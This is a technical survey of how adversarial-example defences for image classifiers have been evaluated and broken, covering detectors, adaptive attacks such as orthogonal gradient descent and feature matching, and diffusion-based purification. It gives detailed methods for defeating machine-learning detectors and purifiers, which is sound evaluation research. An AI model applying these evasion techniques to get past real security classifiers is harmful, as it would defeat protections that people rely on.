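$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Suppose the class scores are 5, 3 and 1. If the detector's score is 0.2, the extra class has the highest score, 6, so $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the detector's score is −0.2, the extra class scores 4 and $G$ keeps the classifier's label. The attacker can run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ as if it were a single classifier. Any image that $G$ assigns to the chosen wrong class fools the classifier and passes the detector.

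The table gives the average l-2 change needed to attack several of the detectors with this function or another loss built for the detector.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
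| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The kernel density detector rejects an image if its representation in the last hidden layer is unlike those of training images from the same class. It was useless on CIFAR-10 from the start, because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original images. On MNIST, it nearly doubled the amount an attack had to change an image, enough that people could begin to notice the change.

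The dropout detector runs the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used a merged function like the one above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the detector's measure of variation, which uses the network's probabilities instead of its raw scores. Probabilities range over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight between the attack's goals suited the whole search. They then replaced the merged function with a search for an image that several fixed versions of the network would all put in the same wrong class. This succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector caught most adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 the detector still increased the change needed about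 fivefold, to 1.1, though the change remained invisible. They called this the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

Another detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST rather than a general property of adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images differ from clean ones in their last principal components, the directions in which ordinary images vary least. In MNIST, these directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always black in clean images and slightly brighter in attacked ones. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

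Developers had not released code for seven of the ten detectors, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. The later correction about stochastic activation pruning shows that a rebuilt defence can differ from the original. Still, the same approach worked against detectors of very different designs, so a few mistakes in rebuilding probably would not change the overall result.

### Wasted perturbation

Most attacks on detectors add the two goals together and minimise

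$$L(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

Here $L$ is low when the classifier outputs the target class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe how this sum can misdirect an attack. The search may use part of the allowed change to push the detector's score further below the threshold than necessary, while the classifier still labels the image correctly. The right $\lambda$ is unknown in advance, and the best value at the start of the search may be wrong at the end.

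Two methods have been proposed for fooling a classifier and a detector at once. Selective gradient descent works on one goal at each step, following the classifier's gradient until the image reaches the target class and then the detector's gradient for as long as the image stays there. But if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent avoids this by removing from each step the part that would affect the other goal.

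For example, suppose the direction (2, 1) is best for fooling the classifier and (−1, 1) is best for evading the detector. A step along (2, 1) makes the image slightly easier to detect. Removing its component along (−1, 1) leaves (1.5, 1.5). To first order, this step has no effect on the detector and keeps 90% of the progress against the classifier.

Neither selective nor orthogonal steps work better against every detector. With an l-infinity bound of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 5%, selective steps reached the target class undetected on 83% of images against Dense Layer Analysis, a detector that examines the network's activations. Orthogonal steps did so on 37%, and the detector's developers had reported at most 13% in their own tests. Against another detector, by Tian and colleagues, orthogonal steps did slightly better, with 93% to 91%. Both methods succeeded every time at the more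 usual bound of 0.031. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack without first understanding the defence. They also beat a detector based on trapdoors and one adapted from methods for finding hidden messages in images, although they tested their own simplified version of the latter.

### Whether detection is easier than classification

Developers often choose detection because it seems easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector for changes up to $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a similarly robust classifier for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$.

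A system that rejects adversarial examples within a distance $\varepsilon$ can be used to classify them correctly within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose the system accepts a clean image $x$ with the correct class and rejects every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that it would misclassify. If an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away, we can search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and return its class. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is in range. By the triangle inequality, every image in the search lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the system rejects anything it would misclassify, so the class returned is correct.

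The search would take far too long to run in practice, but evaluators can use the result to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. If a detector is robust at 8/255, there must be a classifier, however slow, that is robust at 4/255. Tramèr found that for 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier would be far more robust than any known one. Those 12 claims could still be true, but they are hard to believe without a strong adaptive test.

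Recent papers on detectors accept that such tests are necessary, but the quality of their tests varies. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the objective. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks on both parts in its final evaluation. The attack in *USAD* (2026) maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, weighted equally. Bryniarski and colleagues criticise this kind of fixed sum, so the attack may well understate what an attacker could do. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a broader test that combines orthogonal steps, PGD on a weighted sum, and a gradient-free attack to check for masking.

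### How Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether defence developers' own adaptive attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, keeping only one where they expected two to fail for the same reason. Twelve of the thirteen protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. They broke all thirteen, but this does not give a failure rate for the whole field because they picked the defences for variety. They did, however, report every defence they had selected at the start, without dropping any that proved difficult.

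"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" describes the failed attacks on each defence as well as the successful one, because earlier papers had usually shown only the successful attack. The researchers first read each defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses and tested their ideas with simple experiments. They then built a loss, chose a method for optimising it, and revised both when an attack failed. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

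An implausible number in the original paper was often the first clue. Verma and Swami had combined several networks, each trained on a different two-way split of the classes, and reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity bound of 0.5. An attacker can turn any picture grey at that bound, so the original attack must have been failing. The code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and switched to the margin loss, which reduced accuracy at a bound of 0.031 to below 20%. Adding restarts and a separate attack for each wrong class reduced it to below 5%, compared with the claimed 57%.

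### Attacking the whole defence and finding the part that matters

The simplest plan is to treat the complete defence as one function and run gradient steps on it. Pang and colleagues did this only partly when they tested their defence, Mixup Inference. It blends 60% of each input with 40% of another image and averages the network's scores over 15 such blends. They applied it to an adversarially trained network that, without the blending, classified 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. With the blending, they reported 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defence and about 57% against an adaptive one.

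The small gap between those last two figures made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, because an attack designed for a defence should usually do much better than one that ignores it. They found in the code that the developers had made several adversarial examples separately and then averaged the finished images. Averaging failed adversarial examples rarely produces a successful one. Their own attack included the blending and averaged over the blends at every step. With 50 steps of PGD, it reduced accuracy to 43.9%, so at most 1.4 points of the claimed improvement remained. They did not try further restarts because the blending made each run slow.

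Including every part of a defence in an attack is not always practical. An attack may leave out some parts, provided that the evaluator checks the finished examples against the whole defence. A defence by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma uses three networks and random sampling, adds up four terms to get each class score, and then applies a detector. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one, a cross-entropy, differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector, which the attack left out, caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

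### Matching the features of another image

To get past the remaining detector on CIFAR-10, they changed the attacker's objective. Standard attacks look for any image that the classifier gets wrong, and such images often have unusual internal values that a detector can pick up. Feature matching avoids this by imitating a clean image from another class. The attacker picks such an image $x_t$ and minimises

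$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the output of one of the network's layers. If the match is close, the layers after it receive almost the same values as they would for the clean image. They therefore give the same class, and any detector that relies on those values sees nothing unusual. This attack beat the classifier and detector by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma every time on CIFAR-10.

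A detector called The Odds are Odd, by Roth and colleagues, shows why imitation can work better than a stronger version of a standard attack. It rests on the idea that noise affects adversarial examples more than clean images. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over class $i$, measured in raw scores. The detector adds random noise $\eta$ and calculates how much of the lead disappears:

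$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[m_i(x + \eta)\big]$$

It rejects the image if this loss of lead is too large for any class $i$. The invented numbers below show the effect on different kinds of image.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Adversarial, from PGD | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Adversarial, from the Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
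| Adversarial, imitating a clean image | 5 | 5 | 0 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier is wrong, so the wrong class's score ends up with an abnormally large lead over the others. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the class changes, so the image is close enough to the boundary for noise to push it back across. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the lead less sensitive to noise but still abnormally large. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

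Tramèr and colleagues optimised adversarial examples so that their raw scores matched those of a clean image from another class. These examples always fooled the classifier, and Roth and colleagues' detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over random noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had also used EOT, but on the wrong objective.

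Tramèr and colleagues expect that feature matching would probably fail if Roth and colleagues' detector protected an adversarially trained network, because such networks make it hard to match the features of an image from another class with a small change.

### Consistent losses

The warning signs described earlier mostly concern losses that are hard to optimise, but a loss can also be the wrong thing to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If a loss is inconsistent, even a perfect search may end at an image that the classifier labels correctly.

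They found an example in a defence by Yin and colleagues, which seemed to them to have done everything right. It trains one detector per class to recognise that class and to give low scores to altered images of other classes. In one version, the system outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score $h_i$, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack maximised

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

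which is the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker can reach only images A and B within the bound. The score of the correct class comes first, and the system rejects images whose highest score is below 2.

| Image | Scores | Decision | Developers' loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1, 0 | Correct | 1 | −3 |
| A | 7, 6, 0 | Correct | 6 | −1 |
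| B | 2, 3, 0 | Wrong | 3 | 1 |

The developers' loss is highest at A, so a perfect search would return A and the attack would appear to fail, even though B is an adversarial example that the system accepts. The margin loss, which also subtracts the score of the correct class, is highest at B.

Tramèr and colleagues repaired the attack by aiming at each wrong class in turn. They raised the target's margin until the defence chose that class, and then raised its score to avoid rejection. At a false positive rate of 5%, this lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. In another version of the defence, an ordinary classifier picks the class and only that class's detector has to accept the image. The developers' attack tried to raise the score of whichever wrong class was highest, even if the classifier had picked a different one. The same kind of repair lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.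 Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point, which suggests these figures are close to what PGD can achieve.

Even cross-entropy is not strictly consistent, because a misclassified input can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the classifier is right and the loss is 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and another has 0.55, the classifier is wrong but the loss is only 0.80.

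An inconsistent loss is a reason to doubt an attack's result only if the attack fails. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used such a loss against EMPIR, a defence in which three networks vote on the class. They averaged the networks' probabilities, although two matching votes decide the class whatever the third network outputs. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

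### Changing the optimiser

An attack with a good loss can still fail if its search is poor. A defence by Pang and colleagues trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and nothing in its design should mask gradients. Pang and colleagues claimed 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.01, based on attacks with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy to 26% by tripling the step size. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three runs per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

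k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and colleagues that obstructs the gradient on purpose, required a bigger change of method. Its developers claimed 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an ordinary network with this defence, and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. To show that they were not just hiding adversarial examples, they tested examples made on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree. Two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally, and even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. They therefore say little about a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

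Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class along a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1%.

The attack could still use the general slope of the loss across many of these levels. At each step, it sampled 20,000 random perturbations with a typical size of 8/255 and used them to estimate the average slope around the image. After 100 steps, or about two million samples per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same adversarial training without k-Winners-Take-All would have given a far more robust network.

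### Training against a strong attack

Developers often add adversarial training to a new defence and expect the combination to be stronger than either part. It can fail to be stronger if the attack used in training is too weak, as happened with thermometer encoding.

This probably happened with ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, which deletes random pixels from the image, fills them in by matrix estimation, and classifies the result. The developers' main attack used BPDA, with the identity function replacing the whole preprocessing procedure in the gradient calculation, but took only one random draw at each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and then averaged the gradient over 40 draws.

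| Network | BPDA alone | BPDA with 40 draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

With adversarial training alone, the same network reaches over 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. During training, ME-Net's developers had used the weaker attack, which took a single draw at each step.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier from the ordinary version of ME-Net on its own, without the deletion and repair steps. They could not get its accuracy below 10% at 8/255, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged and repaired images had apparently made it slightly robust. They also found that the repaired image was close to the image with the pixels missing, which called into question BPDA's use of the identity as a stand-in. But a more careful version of BPDA, which kept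 the true gradient of the deletion, was a slightly weaker attack.

### The tools already existed

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the thirteen evaluations had failed because of poor method, since well-known techniques were enough to build better attacks. The cases mostly support this, as the attacks relied on PGD, margin losses, feature matching, BPDA and EOT, all already published. One exception is the boundary-following attack on the ensemble by Pang and colleagues, which was developed after they published their defence. But ordinary PGD with better settings had already reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 7%.

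Many developers had tested their defences with an adaptive attack copied from one that broke an earlier defence, without checking whether it suited theirs. Others had made their attacks too complicated. Hu and colleagues built a detector that accepts an image only if random noise leaves its predicted class unchanged and an attack can change that class within a few steps. To test it, they optimised a sum of four losses, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make one very confident adversarial example, then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. This reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial examples. They stress that a simple attack is also easier to fix when it fails, because there are fewer possible causes to investigate.

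## Defences that change the input or the model at test time

An ordinary classifier does the same calculation for every image. Some defences instead clean each image before classifying it, or adjust the network to the image, often in dozens or hundreds of steps. RobustBench excludes most of these defences, and published accuracy figures for the same defence can differ by 40 percentage points.

### Diffusion purification

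A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. It can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a defence called DiffPure. It treats each image in three steps:

1. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the image: $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$.
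2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in many small steps, most of which also add a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The constant $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.9 at the setting used for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an adversarial change of 8/255 is only about 0.06 on this scale. The noise should be large enough to drown out the attacker's change but small enough that the model can still restore the picture.

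Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. This supports using noise as a defence, but the proof is about whole distributions, and an attacker needs only one image that is still misclassified after the defence is applied.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5.44 points better than the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier. The tests used 512 images because the attacks took so much computation. In one experiment, robust accuracy fell to 39.86% when the random denoising was replaced with a deterministic version. The paper presented this as evidence that randomness helps the defence, though randomness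 also makes an attack harder to run properly.

### Four ways to get a gradient

PGD needs the gradient of the whole process, from the classifier's output back through every denoising step to the original image. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory. Attackers have four ways around this memory limit.

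The cheapest is BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. It needs almost no memory but leaves the purifier out of the gradient.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards to find the gradient, rebuilding the intermediate images instead of storing them. In theory the gradient is exact, but a computer must take finite steps, so the rebuilt images can drift from the originals. Suppose each denoising step multiplies a value by 0.9, and the solver undoes each step by multiplying by 1.1. One step forwards and back gives 99% of the original value, but 100 steps each way give only 37%.

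Lee and Kim proposed a shortened chain, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can backpropagate through five steps, for instance, and attack the full defence with the resulting gradient, which only approximates the gradient of the full chain.

With checkpointing, the attacker can compute the exact gradient by storing only the image after each purification step and recalculating the steps one at a time during the backward pass. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this kept memory use constant and took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. On a different purifier, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps on a single small image.

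| Gradient | Main drawback | DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Ignores the purifier | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | Numerical error | 74.38% |
| Shortened chain | Gradient of a slightly different defence | 46.84% |
| Checkpointing | Computing time | 43.53% |

Du and colleagues measured the figure for checkpointing, and Lee and Kim measured the other three. They used different samples of about 500 images, so the three-point gap between the two strongest attacks may be due to chance. The drop of almost 28 points from the adjoint method to the shortened chain is far too large to be due to chance.

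### What the re-evaluations found

Lee and Kim used 200 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. This attack was also stronger than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy even when it used the better gradient. For purifiers, they recommend PGD with averaged gradients, computed through the full defence if memory allows and through a shortened chain otherwise.

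Their results also overturned some conclusions about how to design a purifier. GDMP, a similar defence, guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input image, which also preserves the attacker's change. Under BPDA, guidance seemed to make no difference, with accuracy between 74% and 76% whether it was on or off. Under the stronger attack, GDMP's accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one form of it and 6.88% with another.

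Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Adding a purifier lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

Lee and Kim then proposed their own purifier, which reached 55.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that this was worse than adversarial training, which gave about 66% with the same network design. On ImageNet their purifier did slightly better than the adversarially trained networks, at 42.15% against 39.11%. Their attack on the purifier used gradients computed through shortened chains, so an exact gradient might lower the purifier's figures.

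Other work on purification confirmed that DiffPure is less robust than first reported. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a new purifier, describes an attack using full gradients that lowered DiffPure's accuracy with a larger classifier to 45.83%. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% for that classifier, and Lee and Kim had reported 51.13%.

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if it is implemented correctly. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier implementations and found several faults. In some, rounding probably made the recalculated steps use slightly different noise levels from the originals. Others did not reproduce the same random noise during the backward pass, or left out the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance. Du and colleagues checked for such errors by comparing their checkpointed gradients with ones computed without checkpointing.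 The two agreed to within about one part in a million.

Leaving the guidance out of the gradient calculation mattered most for MimicDiffusion. This defence generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker who omits the guidance gets no useful gradient. The developers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in their gradient calculation and reduced robust accuracy to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 runs.

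The corrected code improved the attack on DiffPure itself by less than the reported comparison suggests. When scoring a single run, Kassis and colleagues lowered accuracy to 48.05%, which they compare with 62.11% in an earlier study that also used full gradients. But using an approximate gradient, Lee and Kim had already lowered accuracy to 46.84% on one classifier and 51.13% on another. The attack with the corrected code did, however, use only ten steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200.

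Du and colleagues found a larger effect on a purifier that removes noise in 1,500 steps using an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks. Hill had helped develop this defence, and its original evaluation with BPDA gave an accuracy of 54.90%. On a version retrained with smoother activation functions, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA but 6.08% when the attack used the exact gradient. BPDA is clearly the weaker attack, but the result for the original weights is less certain.

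### One run, the worst run or a majority vote

The robust accuracy of a random purifier depends on how the tester counts repeated runs. The table shows the chance that an image counts as robust under three rules. It assumes that all wrong runs give the same class and that the correct class loses the vote if six or more of the ten runs are wrong.

| Share of runs that go wrong | One run | Worst of ten runs | Majority of ten runs |
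|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Scoring one run per image is appropriate when an attacker gets a single attempt, but the result is noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues got 48%, 57% and 58% with one run per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 runs per image.

Scoring a defence by its worst run is appropriate when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests underestimate the risk from such an attacker. A login system might lock the attacker out after ten attempts. A spam filter may have no limit, and with enough attempts even a rare error will let an image through. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

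Under a majority vote, the defender purifies each image several times and returns the most common class, instead of relying on a single purification. This makes resubmitting an image much less useful to an attacker, but it multiplies the computation needed for every classification. Kassis and colleagues propose majority voting as the proper way to use a random purifier. They tested both rules on 256 CIFAR-10 images with ten runs.

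| Defence | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The figure of 17.19% probably understates how well the defence would hold up against an attacker with ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues checked ten runs after every attack step and stopped at the first error, so over 100 steps the defence had to classify each image correctly in up to 1,000 runs. An image misclassified once on the attacker's own computer might well be classified correctly in all ten attempts on the real system.

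Du and colleagues make the same objection to counting success at the first broken run. They save the finished adversarial examples and test them separately, with fresh random draws. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack, was reported to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but its examples left accuracy at 61.57% in this separate test. Poor scoring can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

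Excluding the worst-run tests, the stronger attacks give fairly similar results. Under these attacks, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is between about 39% and 51%, depending on the classifier and the test. An undefended network scores 0%, so DiffPure helps, but less than good adversarial training.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that changes broad areas of the image smoothly instead of altering individual pixels, because such changes survive the added noise better. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. The attack limits the change by a measure of visual similarity, not the l-infinity norm, so it does not refute the claim at 8/255. It does count against the broader claim by Nie and colleagues that protection against unforeseen kinds of attack is a main advantage of purification.

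### Purification defences in 2026

Developers keep proposing purifiers, and the quality of their tests still varies. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step and exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) still relies on the shortened chain because full gradients take so much computation.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier, which avoids the dispute over scoring. The attacker in its main test knows the random seed, a generous assumption, but gets gradients only through BPDA, the weakest of the four methods against DiffPure. A good result in that test is therefore weak evidence.

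*TARO* (2026) responds to the smooth attack by Kassis and colleagues. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% under that attack, while the new defence was reportedly much more robust. It also resisted adversarial examples made for another purifier. Both attacks are older than the defence, so neither tests it against an attacker who has studied how it works.

DiffPure's original figures are also still in use. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later tests found its 70.64% to be an overestimate. Yet Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, compare their own randomised classifier, at 76.63%, with DiffPure at 71.29%. The comparison is consistent, because both results come from a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. But stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's figure by 20 points or more,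 so beating the older figure is little evidence of how robust the new classifier is.

### Nine defences that adapt to each image

Purifiers belong to a larger group of defences that adapt to each new image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. They also attacked the underlying classifier without the adaptation, to see how much robustness the adaptation added.

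| Defence | Running time compared with classifier alone | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen and colleagues (bound 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
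| Qian and colleagues | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine defences were less robust than claimed. Four made an already robust classifier slightly worse, and one made no difference. In these cases, most or all of the robustness came from adversarially training the classifier, and the adaptation mainly made the robustness harder to measure.

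The purifier by Yoon and colleagues is the exception, raising the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 33.7%. That is still far below the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in the table. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% for the same defence, which suggests that the figure is reliable.

The defence by Kang and colleagues passes the image's features through a layer designed to pull small disturbances back towards a stable state. They tested it by running AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and trying the resulting images on the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it failed on most images because the classifier was already robust. Most of the test images were therefore unmodified, which made the result misleading. Croce, Gowal and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on every image and kept the result whether or not it had fooled the classifier.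 This lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, just below that of the classifier alone. Lee and Kim later lowered it to 49.28% by backpropagating through the whole defence.

Alfarra and colleagues claimed 79.2% accuracy for their defence. An attack that uses only the predicted class reduced this to exactly the accuracy of the underlying classifier.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues extended the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues with steps for this kind of defence. They warn that BPDA with the identity function can be weak when the defence runs for many steps. In their own tests, they combined direct attacks with adversarial examples transferred from the underlying classifier. For some randomised defences, they also fixed the random seed to see whether the adaptation or the randomness caused the result. Nie and colleagues followed the suggestion of Croce, Gowal and colleagues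 to include attacks that ignore the defence and attacks that use no gradients.

They still consider adaptation at test time promising. Their results suggest that evaluations of every such defence should also report the classifier's robust accuracy without the defence and the running time the defence adds.

### How much computing the attacker may use

An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times. If the purifier takes 100 denoising steps, the attack runs the denoising network 400,000 times for one image and about 200 million times for a test on 512 images, before counting gradient calculations. Du and colleagues report that even a 100-step attack can take several days.

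Researchers disagree about how to respond to the amount of computing required. *NADD* treats it as a reason to use an approximate gradient. *ADBM* says a reliable evaluation is worth the computing, because the alternative is a false sense of security. The second view is more convincing for a white-box claim with no stated limit on computing. An evaluator has to attack hundreds of images to estimate an accuracy, while a real attacker may need only one, so an attack that takes too much computing for a university laboratory to test may still be feasible for an attacker.

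A developer could instead put the limit into the threat model and claim, for example, 60% accuracy against an attacker who can run the denoising network at most 10,000 times per image. That claim would be testable and might be useful for a system where each attack has little value. It would also have to hold against better attacks within the same limit. Wang and colleagues report that their attack works within 10 to 30 steps, and Kassis and colleagues made theirs up to 41 times faster by running the random draws in parallel and stopping once the attack succeeds.

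The defender also has to run the long calculation on every image, attacked or not. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. A majority vote over ten runs would take ten times as long.

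## Documented checks and how long they took

Running an attack on a purifier can take days of computing time, but the expert's own work often takes only hours. Researchers who break defences rarely report in their papers how long the work took. The best record is *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020), in which Carlini recorded his terminal from first opening a defence's code to breaking it, just under two and a half hours later.

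### The trapdoor defence

The defence, by Shan and colleagues, detects adversarial examples by planting a weakness in the network for attacks to exploit. During training, the developers add a fixed pattern, called a trapdoor or honeypot, to some of the images and teach the network to misclassify any image that contains it. This gives a gradient attack an easy way to cause an error, so the adversarial examples it finds tend to produce the same activity inside the network as the pattern does.

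The developers average the network's hidden values over many images that contain the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature, $\phi$. For each new image, the detector compares the hidden values $h(x)$ with the signature:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x), \phi) = \frac{h(x) \cdot \phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system rejects an image whose similarity is above a threshold.

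Shan and colleagues measured the detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean image, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

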